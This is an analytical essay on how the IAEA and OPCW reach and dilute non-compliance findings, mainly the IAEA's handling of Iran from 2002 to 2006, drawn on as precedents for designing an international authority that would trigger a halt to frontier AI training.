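# IAEA and OPCW non-compliance findings as precedents for an AI trigger authority

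## The trigger authority proposed for AI and the two agencies taken as precedents

A trigger authority is a body whose determination activates a treaty's obligation to halt AI training. The idea comes from proposals for international agreements on frontier AI, the most capable models under development. These proposals are meant to stop training before humans could lose control of such models, so someone has to declare when the danger is too close. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would give this task to a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models. No AI safety institute has ever made such a decision.

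Two older agencies have made similar decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states neither keep nor use chemical weapons. Each has a secretariat, the permanent staff who inspect, analyse and report under a Director General. Each also has policy organs, bodies of member states that vote on what the secretariat reports. The IAEA has dealt with Iran's case since 2002, and the OPCW has dealt with Syria's since 2013. The cases are useful to compare because the member states on the IAEA's Board of Governors made the decisive finding on Iran, while the OPCW's secretariat made the one on Syria.

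### Four steps inside one word

A finding is a formal conclusion that something happened or that a state broke a rule, but in ordinary use the word covers at least four separate acts. The first is establishing facts, as when inspectors swab a workshop and their laboratory detects enriched uranium where the state has declared none. The second is deciding whether those facts amount to a breach of the treaty. The third is referring the matter to a body with greater powers, and the fourth is imposing consequences, such as sanctions. Years can pass between one act and the next, and the process can stop after any of them.

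Even specialists conflate a finding of non-compliance with the report to the UN Security Council. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, lists the year of the IAEA's non-compliance finding against each of six states, and dates Iran's to 2006. The Board voted to find Iran non-compliant in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006.

*The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement* (Findlay, 2020) describes a pattern in weapons treaties in which secretariats gather evidence and raise the alarm, governing bodies judge compliance, and only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions. The IAEA and the OPCW both follow this pattern.

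| Step | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Establish facts | Secretariat | Technical Secretariat |
| Give them a legal label | Board of Governors | Executive Council or Conference of the States Parties |
| Refer the matter | Board, to the Security Council and the UN General Assembly | Council or Conference, to the same two UN bodies |
| Impose consequences | Board and General Conference, within narrow limits; Security Council | Conference, within narrow limits; Security Council |

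Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a single network of institutes would oversee audits, judge whether a risk is unacceptable and pause the development itself, without referring the case to another body. The treaty would also set the consequence in advance, whereas weapons treaties leave enforcement vague. Findlay attributes this vagueness to states' reluctance to specify penalties they might one day face.

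### The IAEA: inspectors report, states find

The IAEA was established under its Statute in 1957, before the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that now accounts for much of its inspection work. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection, on all their nuclear material, and each signs a safeguards agreement with the agency. Suspected cheating therefore falls under both the Statute and the state's own agreement, which differ slightly.

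Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors determine whether a state is complying and report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report on to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy at once any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred" and reports the non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference, in which every member sits, may also suspend a persistent violator's rights of membership by a two-thirds vote, if the Board recommends it. None of these measures would hurt a state that has little need of the agency's help.

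Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the agency, breaks the paragraph into numbered steps in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* and makes the Board's formal finding a separate step. He is right to do so, because the Statute has inspectors "determining" whether a state complies and has the Board "find" that it does not, with no explanation of how the two relate. The sequence is automatic only once a majority of governments has agreed that there is something to report, even though most of the verbs come with "shall".

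Discretion enters before that vote too. According to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2011), the Board's rules of procedure leave it largely to the Director General whether to report. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, adds that the Director General may try to settle a problem with the state before the Board hears of it, and that the Board has not always reported clear cases to the Security Council. It sent its reports on Romania and Libya there "for information purposes only", and the Council took the hint and did nothing. (Diplomats call the Board's report to the Security Council a referral. As Findlay points out, the legal texts only ever speak of reporting.)

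The IAEA Board did not find South Korea or Egypt in non-compliance, although both had failed to declare nuclear material or activities and, according to Carlson, the Board considered the breaches very serious. Carlson attributes the failures to causes such as poor training and weak regulators, which a Board can reasonably treat differently from a hidden weapons programme. But IAEA members have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance, so no written rule separates the two kinds of case.

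The Board that decides this has 35 members. The outgoing Board designates the states most advanced in nuclear technology, so the leading nuclear powers always have seats, and the General Conference elects 22 others for two-year terms. Each member has one vote and none has a veto. Decisions require a simple majority of votes cast, not counting abstentions, and two-thirds of the members must attend. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT, can sit on the Board and vote on whether a party to the NPT has kept its safeguards agreement.

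The Director General is also less independent than the word "technical" suggests. The Board appoints him, and Article VII of the Statute puts him under the Board's authority and control. The same article forbids him and his staff to take instructions from any source outside the agency, but the Board is part of the agency, so the ban does not cover its instructions.

### "Not able to verify"

Safeguards agreements give the Board another ground for acting. Article 19 of Iran's agreement, published in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Iran and the Agency* (1974), applies when the Board finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. Diversion here means using nuclear material to make weapons, which the state has promised not to do. The Board can therefore act without finding that diversion took place.

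The negotiators who drafted the model for these agreements wanted this ground because they doubted that inspectors would ever catch a state with a bomb. In Carlson's reconstruction, they thought real cases were unlikely to be clear-cut, so the Board needed to be able to act if suspicion remained after the agency had done what it could. He also considers a refusal to cooperate enough by itself, since a state that blocks inspection makes verification impossible.

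The state has some protection, because the Board must take account of how much assurance the inspections have given and must allow the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. Carlson expects an outright conclusion of diversion to require the usual standard of international fact-finding, the balance of probabilities. The evidence must make diversion more likely than not, so "We don't know what it was for" would not be enough. Once the Board has made an Article 19 finding, the state has few ways to challenge it. Iran can bring most disputes about its agreement before a tribunal of three arbitrators, but Article 22 excludes findings under Article 19 and any action that the Board bases on them. The Board can also demand urgent steps from Iran under Article 18 while an arbitration is running.

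Under the Statute the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but under Article 19 it "may", and commentators disagree about what "may" allows. Carlson argues that it lets the Board report on the basis of unresolved suspicion, but not hold back a finding once made. Findlay takes the agreements to give the agency flexibility over whether a case goes to the Security Council at all. Carlson's evidence is a review of the negotiating history written by American participants, because the official records are not available. The review may well be right about what the drafters meant, but the Board has behaved as though it had a choice, at least over timing. It found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 and, according to The Express Tribune (2026), voted to report that finding to the Security Council only in September 2026.

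An agency can also lose the ability to verify without any new concealment. After the military attacks on Iran in June 2025, the IAEA decided by the end of that month to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety (IAEA, 2026).

This ground is the closest thing in nuclear law to the AI problem. The British AI safety institute has said, in a passage that Scholefield and colleagues quote, that its tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. An institute in that position could more easily say that it cannot rule out a danger than prove that the danger exists. A treaty that accepted the weaker statement as a trigger would need to specify how much doubt is enough to justify action, which Article 19 only partly does.

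### The OPCW: higher majorities and a missing task

The OPCW applies a single treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, and every member is a party to it. Article VIII of the convention creates three organs. The Conference of the States Parties, which the OPCW calls its "principal and plenary organ", meets annually. The Executive Council, whose 41 member states serve two-year terms by rotation, handles compliance between those meetings. The Technical Secretariat carries out inspections.

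On paper, the Secretariat's duty is more limited than that of the IAEA's inspectors. Article VIII has it inform the Council of "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties about compliance" that it could not resolve with the state concerned, rather than report non-compliance as such. According to Findlay, a state, not the Secretariat, formally brings a case of non-compliance before the Council, although the staff can raise one informally. The Council then consults the state concerned and may ask it to redress the situation by a set date. If that is not enough, the Council can inform all parties, take the matter to the Conference or recommend measures. In cases of particular gravity and urgency, it takes the matter directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

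The Council generally works by consensus, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*. Without consensus, a decision of substance needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 28 of 41, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In July 2020 the Council adopted a decision on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. That was one vote more than it needed. The IAEA Board's September 2026 vote to report Iran was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, which was more than enough under the Board's rule. Under the OPCW Council's rule, the 35-member Board would have needed 24 votes, and the motion would have failed.

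The Conference also needs a two-thirds majority on matters of substance, but only of the members present and voting. Its chair must first defer the vote for 24 hours and seek consensus in that time. Because abstentions do not count, a proposal that stalls in the Council may have a better chance before the full membership.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that suspects another of non-compliance can demand a challenge inspection, though *Article IX* urges states to try to clear up their doubts by consultation first. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council, or 31 states, vote to stop it, which Findlay calls a red-light procedure. Governments that oppose the inspection must therefore assemble a majority, whereas for a finding or a referral the governments that want to act must do so. Whoever designs an AI halt will have to decide whether its supporters or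 its opponents must assemble the majority.

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the penalties. If a state ignores the Executive Council's deadline, the Conference may, on the Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend the state's rights under the Convention until it conforms. It cannot expel the state, because Article VIII rules out loss of membership. If banned activities could seriously damage the Convention's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures, but each government decides whether to take them. The Conference first recommended such measures in November 2023, over Syria, as OPCW (2023) announced. In cases of particular gravity, the Conference must bring the issue to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto action there, a power no state has at the IAEA or the OPCW.

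None of these provisions expressly gives any organ the task of attribution, which means naming who carried out a chemical attack, as distinct from establishing that one took place. The closest is *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, a part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex. It covers investigations that begin with a challenge under Article IX or under Article X, which deals with assistance and protection against chemical weapons. In the text reprinted by Acts Online, the final report is to summarise the inspection's "factual findings". Inspectors are also to include any information that might help identify a weapon's origin. This information is evidence for an attribution, but nobody is assigned to make one under the annex. According to a fact sheet from the International Peace Institute (2017), the teams collected evidence of use to establish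 violations of the Convention, but not the additional evidence that a war-crimes case would require.

The gap between proving use and identifying the user probably mattered little when people pictured one state attacking another, because proof of use would largely identify the attacker. In Syria's civil war, which had several armed parties, proof of a chlorine attack did not show who had carried it out. The Convention allows the Conference to delegate further functions to the Secretariat, and in 2018 the Conference gave it the job of identifying perpetrators in Syria, a step that Findlay calls controversial.

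### Accept, dilute, attack

Once a secretariat or policy organ has made a finding, governments can accept it (adopt it and act on it), dilute it (soften, narrow or delay it) or attack it (contest the mandate, method, evidence or staff behind it).

Suppose a secretariat finds nerve agent in an undeclared store in the invented country of Arvania. The member states accept the finding if they adopt the report and suspend Arvania's voting rights. They dilute the finding if they replace "violation" with "open questions" and ask for another report in six months. Arvania attacks the finding if its ambassador claims that the laboratory mixed up the samples and that the team leader works for a foreign intelligence service.

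These words describe what governments do, whether or not they are right to do it. Laboratories do sometimes mix up samples, and a Board that waits may only be giving the state the hearing that Article 19 requires. Different governments can respond to the same finding in all three ways at once. Dilution can also begin before any government votes, when a Director General picks a milder word for what the inspectors found.

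## Iran from 2002 to 2004, when breaches were reported but not called non-compliance

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group told a press conference in Washington that Iran was building undeclared nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Several governments had been telling the IAEA about possible secret work in Iran since the early 1990s. According to *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015), the agency could act this time because the allegations were specific and public. In September Mohamed ElBaradei, the Director General, asked Iran's vice-president to confirm the allegations and arranged to visit both sites in October, but the visit didn't take place until February 2003.

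Iran then declared a pilot plant and a main plant at Natanz for enriching uranium, which means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. Uranium enriched to a low level can fuel power stations, and highly enriched uranium can be used in bombs. Both plants were to use centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas. Iran planned about 1,000 centrifuges for the pilot plant and more than 50,000 for the main one.

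Iran breached its safeguards agreement by hiding nuclear material and experiments for years. The secret construction at Natanz is not among the failures ElBaradei listed for the Board on 6 June 2003 in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Under rules in force since 1976, Iran had to hand over a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material entered it. Iran did not accept a stricter rule, requiring notice as soon as a state decides to build, until the month of ElBaradei's visit.

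### Missing gas and mislabelled waste

After repeated enquiries from the IAEA, a supplier country confirmed that it had sent uranium to Iran. Iran then admitted receiving about 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds in 1991 without reporting them. It claimed it had no duty to report them because the shipment came to less than one "effective kilogram", a safeguards unit that counts natural uranium at a tiny fraction of its weight. ElBaradei rejected the argument in his June report. A state must announce imports above that threshold in advance, but Iran had to report all material of this kind.

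Inspectors examining the shipment in March 2003 noticed that one small cylinder of hexafluoride was lighter than Iran had declared. Iranian officials said that 1.9 kilograms had escaped through leaking valves. The agency's centrifuge experts were already suspicious, because Iran claimed to have developed its machines from published sources and simulations without ever feeding gas into them, which no other country had managed. In October Iran admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, between 1999 and 2002. The tests had raised the share of uranium-235 from about 0.7 per cent, the level in natural uranium, to 1.2 per cent. They also meant that Iran should have declared the workshop, because a state must declare any plant that separates isotopes, though not a workshop that only makes centrifuge parts.

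Laboratory analysis of waste revealed some of Iran's work on conversion, the chemistry that turns uranium concentrate into hexafluoride or metal. Iran had said it had designed a large conversion plant at Esfahan without testing the hardest steps. In July 2003, however, the analysis showed depleted uranium tetrafluoride, which Iran had denied producing. Iran then admitted making the compound from uranium it had previously written off as lost in processing. By October it had acknowledged making practically all the important conversion materials in experiments between 1981 and 1993.

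Two more programmes came to light that month. Iran had enriched uranium with lasers, partly at a site its officials had described in August as a former centre for fusion research. It had also separated a small amount of plutonium from irradiated uranium between 1988 and 1992. Most of these activities involved little material, but they covered both main routes to a bomb.

### How a swipe sample works

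Work with uranium releases invisible particles that can cling to surfaces for years. Inspectors look for them by wiping a bench or a machine with a clean cloth, which they seal in a bag. A laboratory then finds any uranium particles on the cloth and measures their proportion of uranium-235. Uranium is highly enriched if that proportion is 20 per cent or more. Inspectors compare the results with the state's declared stocks and ask the state to explain any result that matches nothing in them.

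Inspectors took swipe samples at the Natanz pilot plant between March and May 2003, before Iran had brought any nuclear material into the building. The plant's own operations should not have left any enriched uranium there, but the samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA gave Iran the results in June. In August, Iran blamed contamination from centrifuge parts it had bought abroad, which contradicted its earlier claim that the programme was entirely home-grown.

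The Kalaye workshop was harder to sample. Iran argued that it had to allow such visits and swipes only if an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access than ordinary safeguards, was in force. In March it let inspectors into part of the workshop but kept one building shut, saying it had no keys. By the time it allowed swipes in August, it had substantially altered the premises. The samples still showed highly enriched and low-enriched uranium particles that matched nothing Iran had declared.

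To test Iran's contamination explanation, inspectors swiped imported and Iranian-made parts separately. They asked for a list of where each part came from and asked to see the centrifuges from Kalaye. Iranian officials first said they had scrapped these machines, then produced them at Natanz at the end of October. The laboratory results were not due until December, after the Board's meeting. By September 2005, according to Anna Langenbach of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched particles, but not for all the contamination. The swipes had shown that Iran's declarations were incomplete, but had not proved that Iran had made highly enriched uranium itself.

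### Failures and breaches

In his June report, ElBaradei wrote that Iran had "failed to meet its obligations" under its safeguards agreement. He listed five failures and called their number "a matter of concern", but he did not use the words "breach" or "non-compliance".

The Director General was much harsher on 10 November, in a later IAEA report under the same title (2003). He described an Iranian policy of concealment that had lasted until the previous month and had led to "breaches of its obligation to comply" with the agreement. He also said the failures had become a cause of "serious concerns". But this report does not use the term "non-compliance" either.

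Findlay dates the change of vocabulary to 2003, when the secretariat decided it was no longer bound to use the word "non-compliance" in each case. Hans Blix, ElBaradei's predecessor, had used it about North Korea ten years earlier. Goldschmidt, the agency's former head of safeguards, argues in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that breaching an obligation to comply is the same as being in non-compliance. That is true in ordinary English, but Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute uses "non-compliance" for what must be reported to the Security Council, so leaving the word out gave governments more room to avoid a report.

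In the most disputed sentence of the November report, ElBaradei wrote that there was "no evidence" to date that the undeclared material and activities were related to a nuclear weapons programme. John Bolton, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, called this impossible to believe. But in the report's next sentence, ElBaradei warned that because of Iran's past concealment, the agency would need time before it could conclude that the programme was exclusively peaceful. He was not clearing Iran, but he chose his phrase badly, because eighteen years of hidden centrifuge work is at least circumstantial evidence, though far from proof. An AI safety institute that reported "no evidence" of danger after limited tests would invite the same misunderstanding.

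Iran disliked the report too. According to *Iran has complaints over IAEA report* (2003), in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, President Mohammad Khatami said the plutonium work was for medical purposes and blamed the concealment on American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear activities and impose sanctions.

### Why the Board stopped short of a finding

In September 2003 the Board gave Iran until the end of October to remedy its failures and asked ElBaradei for a report that would let it "draw definitive conclusions". Britain, France and Germany made a deal with Iran before that report arrived.

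The British, French and German foreign ministers visited Tehran on 21 October 2003. Iran promised to cooperate fully with the IAEA, to sign an Additional Protocol and to suspend enrichment and reprocessing (the separation of plutonium from used fuel). The ministers said that if Iran kept these promises, the Board should be able to resolve "the immediate situation". Goldschmidt writes that this was understood to mean that the three governments would not seek a referral in November. On 10 November, the day of ElBaradei's report, Iran told the agency that it accepted the protocol and was suspending enrichment and reprocessing. Goldschmidt considers this the main reason why the Board did not report Iran to the Security Council that month.

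The United States pressed the Board throughout for a referral to the Security Council, while the three European governments withheld their support during the talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*. Britain told the Board that scrutiny of Iran, "and appropriate action as a result", was vital to the safeguards system (United Kingdom, 2003), but its deal with Iran depended on leaving the case with the IAEA for the time being.

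Iran had leverage because it had promised the protocol but not yet signed it. Khatami said future cooperation would depend on what the Board decided. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Slapped for Clandestine Nuclear Activities*, Iran implied at the Board's meeting that it might abandon the protocol if it disagreed with the resolution, but later relented. A CIA report to Congress that month warned that Iran might use its enrichment technology covertly even under the more intrusive inspections.

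ElBaradei was open about the breaches, and announced early in November that his report would contain new ones, according to Dawn's *Tehran has violated safeguards* (2003). But he also praised Iran's "active cooperation and openness" since September and told the Board that Iran had taken the urgent steps the Board had demanded. He left governments to decide whether to call the breaches non-compliance, while giving those who favoured patience their best argument. By September 2005 he explicitly favoured keeping diplomacy open, and welcomed a resolution that again put off referral.

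On 26 November the Board adopted a resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). In it, the Board "strongly deplores" Iran's past failures and breaches and expresses "the gravest concern" that Iran enriched uranium and separated plutonium in undeclared facilities. It also welcomes Iran's offer of cooperation and its talks with Britain, France and Germany. The Board did not find Iran in non-compliance or report it to the Security Council.

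The Board came closest to a threat in paragraph 8, where it promised to meet immediately and consider all its options if "further serious Iranian failures" came to light. This committed governments to meet but not to decide anything, and nobody defined "serious". The Board had accepted all of the secretariat's facts but weakened their legal effect.

### The same word in other cases

The Board had made three findings of non-compliance before the Iranian case. By early 2005 it had dealt with three more countries but had used the term "non-compliance" for only one of them.

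| Case | What had come to light | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | A secret enrichment programme, exposed by inspections after the Gulf War | Found non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council |
| Romania, 1992 | Plutonium work under the communist regime, disclosed by the new government | Found non-compliance and reported it for information only |
| North Korea, 1993 | Unresolved questions about its nuclear material and a refusal to admit inspectors | Found non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council |
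| Iran, 2003 | Undeclared imports, conversion, enrichment and plutonium work | Deplored "failures and breaches" but made no finding |
| Libya, 2004 | A secret weapons programme, which Libya had admitted | Found non-compliance and reported it for information, with praise |
| South Korea, 2004 | Undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments | Expressed serious concern but made no finding |
| Egypt, 2005 | Undeclared uranium and thorium, and irradiation experiments | Endorsed a chairman's summary but made no finding |

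North Korea's case shows how fast the procedure can run. Blix reported non-compliance on 31 March 1993, and the Board made its finding the next day, by 28 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions. The Security Council was slower. It issued a mild statement within a week but did not agree on a resolution until 11 May, and Chinese opposition kept the Council from demanding that North Korea return to compliance. It imposed sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon.

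ElBaradei described Libya in nearly the same words he had used about Iran, saying it was "in breach of its obligation to comply". This time the Board made a finding of non-compliance within weeks, while commending Libya for the steps it was taking to correct the breaches. The finding did Libya no visible harm. The Security Council's president then welcomed its cooperation, the United States lifted sanctions, and in 2008 Libya took a seat on the Council.

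South Korea reported its own breaches to the IAEA. In June 2004, while preparing its first declaration under its Additional Protocol, it discovered that scientists at a state institute had carried out undeclared laboratory experiments. It insisted that the government had neither known of them nor authorised them. The Board noted that the quantities were small and the cooperation good, and responded only with a summary by its chairman. Goldschmidt thinks politics influenced this decision too. He argues that reporting South Korea first would have been embarrassing, because the Board had not yet found Iran in non-compliance for much worse breaches and South Korea was taking part in the Six-Party Talks on North Korea's weapons.

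The next case was Egypt, which had failed to declare material that included 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride and fuel rods enriched to 10 per cent. Some of its undeclared experiments had continued until 2003. Egypt said it had been unclear about its obligations for small quantities used in research. The Board again settled for a chairman's summary, and Goldschmidt thinks the South Korean precedent probably helped Egypt. If he is right about both cases, the delay over Iran made it harder to call South Korea non-compliant, and the leniency towards South Korea then made it harder to call Egypt non-compliant.

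### Consistency against discretion

Goldschmidt does not claim that these cases were equally grave. He saw no sign of military involvement in South Korea or Egypt, and no policy of concealment like Iran's. But he argues that the Board confused how serious a breach was with whether one had occurred. He considers failing to declare nuclear material over many years to be non-compliance, regardless of the amount or any later regret by the state. He thinks the Board should apply the term consistently and then adjust the consequences, as it did with Libya. The IAEA stopped mentioning Egypt in its annual reports after the one for 2004, although it had not published a resolution of the case. In a separate commentary, Goldschmidt (2009) warned that the agency's credibility was at stake.

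Goldschmidt proposes that whenever the Director General sends the Board a special report on one state's safeguards problems, the Board should treat it as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General explicitly writes that it is not. He thinks the secretariat is unlikely to respond by hiding awkward cases in its annual safeguards report, whose full text only member states receive, because it would be disgraced if a case it had played down turned out to involve a secret programme. He also wanted the Board to go back and find South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance, and to report them to the Security Council for information only. An AI treaty could use a similar default, under which a warning from the technical staff would count as a trigger unless they stated otherwise. Member states would then have to argue about the consequences, because they could no longer avoid them by describing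 the problem in milder terms.

Findlay agrees that the record is uneven. None of the cases followed the straightforward path in the Statute, and he complains that the IAEA has swept some states' troubling records "under the rug" of general assessments. He wants the agency to publish its annual safeguards report, with more detail on individual countries. But he rejects an automatic procedure. He argues that a tighter definition would help least in the ambiguous cases where people most want one, and that the IAEA needs room for diplomatic and technical solutions that nobody foresaw. He even approves of the secretariat's decision to stop routinely using the word "non-compliance", because it keeps the technical staff out of politics and makes the Board take responsibility for the judgement.

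The case for discretion is that a state has a reason to cooperate while it still hopes to avoid being called non-compliant. South Korea is the best example. It cooperated fully under its Additional Protocol, and the secretariat concluded in the safeguards report for 2007 that all of the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. But South Korea had come forward before the Board made any decision, so it might have cooperated just as fully after a mild finding.

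Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and suspended enrichment, which its safeguards agreement did not require. In June 2004 it announced that it would resume making centrifuges and broke IAEA seals on equipment, as Langenbach recounts. A new agreement with the three European governments restored the suspension that November. Not calling the breaches non-compliance had gained the inspectors better access and slowed the programme for a time, though Iran could withdraw both concessions whenever it chose.

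North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT almost three weeks before the Board's vote, so that withdrawal does not show that a finding drives a state away. Its departure from the IAEA is better evidence. In June 1994 the Board made a new finding and suspended the agency's non-medical assistance, and North Korea left three days later. But North Korea was reacting to a penalty as well as a finding, so its departure is weak evidence of how Iran would have reacted to the word "non-compliance" alone.

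The softer wording also gave Iran a legal argument. After the Board reported it to the Security Council in 2006, Iran claimed that the step had no legal basis because the inspectors had never found any "non-compliance". Goldschmidt answers that the Board had reported Libya to the Council in 2004 on the basis of a report that did not contain the word either. In 2009 he was still urging the IAEA to rebut Iran's claim officially. The Board itself had used the word in a September 2005 resolution, which relied on the breaches ElBaradei had reported in November 2003.

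## Iran in 2005 and 2006, the Board's finding and the report to the Security Council

In August 2005 Iran restarted its uranium conversion plant at Esfahan, which makes the gas for its centrifuges. Iran had agreed with Britain, France and Germany in November 2004 to keep the plant idle while the four governments negotiated. Findlay attributes the restart to the new government of Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who had won the presidential election in June.

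The restart ended the talks, but it did not breach Iran's safeguards agreement. Inspectors had access to the plant, and the agreement did not require the suspension, which Iran had promised to the Europeans. The Board's resolution of 11 August (IAEA, 2005) called the suspension "voluntary" and "non-legally binding" and urged Iran to restore it. Iran refused. Britain, France and Germany had kept the case away from the Security Council for two years, but then joined the United States in pushing for a referral.

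ElBaradei's report of 2 September 2005 contained little new. It listed Iran's known failures again and noted "good progress" in correcting them, but complained that after two and a half years of inspections Iran's full transparency was "indispensable and overdue". Findlay sees no smoking gun in the report, and nothing that looked like a trigger for referral to the Security Council.

### Two findings and a postponement

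On 24 September 2005 the Board adopted resolution GOV/2005/77. In the first operative paragraph, it found that Iran's many failures and breaches, "as detailed in GOV/2003/75", constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C of the Statute. GOV/2003/75 is ElBaradei's report of 10 November 2003, so the finding of non-compliance came twenty-two months after the report and rested on facts the Board had previously only deplored. The restart at Esfahan determined the timing of the finding.

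Some new information had come to light in between. In February 2004 ElBaradei reported that Iran had left details of its centrifuge research out of what was supposed to be a full account, and he called this "a matter of serious concern". Three months earlier the Board had promised to meet at once if further serious failures emerged, so the omission could have served as grounds for a finding, but the Board did not base the first paragraph of its resolution on it.

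Even specialists can confuse what prompted the finding with its legal basis. Security Council Report's *GOV/2005/77*, a one-sentence summary of the resolution, describes the non-compliance as Iran's refusal to suspend enrichment and ratify the Additional Protocol. The Board did deplore Iran's restart of suspended work, but only in the preamble. The summary is wrong about the legal basis, though it fairly describes why the vote took place that month.

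In the second paragraph, the Board found separately that Iran's history of concealment, the nature of its activities and the "resulting absence of confidence" that its programme was peaceful had raised questions within the Security Council's competence. This finding corresponds to Article III.B.4 of the Statute, which requires the agency to notify the Council of such questions. The doubt about Iran's programme still existed, whereas Iran was correcting most of the past breaches covered by the first finding. This doubt resembles the "not able to verify" ground in Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, but the Board did not cite that article.

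Peter Jenkins, Britain's governor on the Board at the time, explains the pairing in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*. He says that Board members have asked whether a breach has implications for international peace and security, and have never treated non-compliance as a purely technical matter. In his account, they made the connection between non-compliance and security visible in this resolution.

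In the third paragraph the Board put off the referral, saying that it would address the "timing and content" of "the report required under Article XII.C" but giving no date. By writing "required", the Board acknowledged that it owed the Security Council a report. The Europeans had wanted ElBaradei to report back on Iran's conduct by the November meeting, but according to the Arms Control Association they dropped the deadline for fear of losing votes.

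The fourth paragraph lists requests that Iran's safeguards agreement did not require it to meet. The Board urged Iran to suspend enrichment-related work again, ratify the Additional Protocol promptly and reconsider building a heavy-water reactor, a type well suited to making plutonium. It also asked for access to individuals, purchasing records and some military workshops.

### Who voted for it, and why

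The resolution passed by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. The Board had adopted its earlier resolutions on Iran by consensus. Venezuela voted against, and Russia, China, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan, Mexico and six others abstained. The Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards* (2005) describes the country votes as confidential but prints a leaked list, which matches the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005). The abstentions did not block the finding, but under the OPCW Council's rule the sponsors would have fallen two votes short.

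The sponsors' first draft would have referred Iran to the Security Council immediately. It proved too controversial, and Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, said the sponsors had changed it for partners who wanted more time for diplomacy. The Board was able to adopt the finding because the sponsors had separated it from the referral.

In a statement published by Iran Watch as *Press Release Regarding Adoption by IAEA Board of Governors of Resolution* (2005), Russia still objected to "ambiguous assessments" in the text and wanted the case kept within the agency. Alexander Rumyantsev, the head of Russia's nuclear agency, went further in Nuclear Engineering International, arguing that Iran had a right to enrich uranium and that other states could therefore only "advise and recommend" a suspension. China also thought the IAEA could settle the matter. In an earlier letter about the August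 resolution, circulated by the United Nations (2005), Venezuela complained that some states had been shut out of the drafting and that the Board was undermining the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

ElBaradei was against the finding too. Jenkins writes that he openly wanted to spare the member states from taking the step, and that Iran would probably never have been found non-compliant if the decision had been his. Jenkins also suspects that ElBaradei's private lobbying lost the sponsors some votes among non-aligned countries. Findlay doubts this, because Iran's own diplomacy and the solidarity of those countries probably mattered more. Either way, the head of the technical staff was more reluctant than a majority of the governments he served, which is a reason to doubt that giving an AI trigger to a technical chief would lead to quicker decisions.

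### Was India's vote part of a deal?

India unexpectedly voted in favour. It was pursuing nuclear cooperation with the United States, and observers told Nuclear Engineering International that the vote reflected this new relationship. At home, the government's left-wing allies accused it of "surrendering" to American pressure, according to a Press Trust of India report carried in *India: IAEA vote to avert Iran's confrontation with West*.

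India's reasoning is the best evidence for the charge. The Embassy of India's *Explanation of Vote on Draft Resolution on the Iran Nuclear Issue* (2005) argued that a finding of non-compliance "is not justified", given Iran's progress in correcting its breaches, and that the situation was not a threat to international peace and security. India still voted for a resolution that found non-compliance and declared the matter fit for the Security Council. Russia had similar doubts and abstained.

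The Indian government denied any link the same day. "Nothing could be further from the truth", the Ministry of External Affairs said in its *Briefing by MEA Official Spokesperson on Draft Resolution on Iran in IAEA* (2005). The ministry said it had negotiated with the Europeans, who had met its two main demands by keeping the case out of the Security Council for the time being and allowing more time for talks.

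The drafting history gives this some support. Ramachandran (2005), in *Indian vote surprises Iran*, reports the Iranian embassy's complaint that India had opposed the resolution all week and rejected two earlier drafts, which the embassy meant as evidence of a sudden reversal. But if those drafts contained the immediate referral and India objected mainly to that, it had a reason to change its mind when the sponsors took the referral out.

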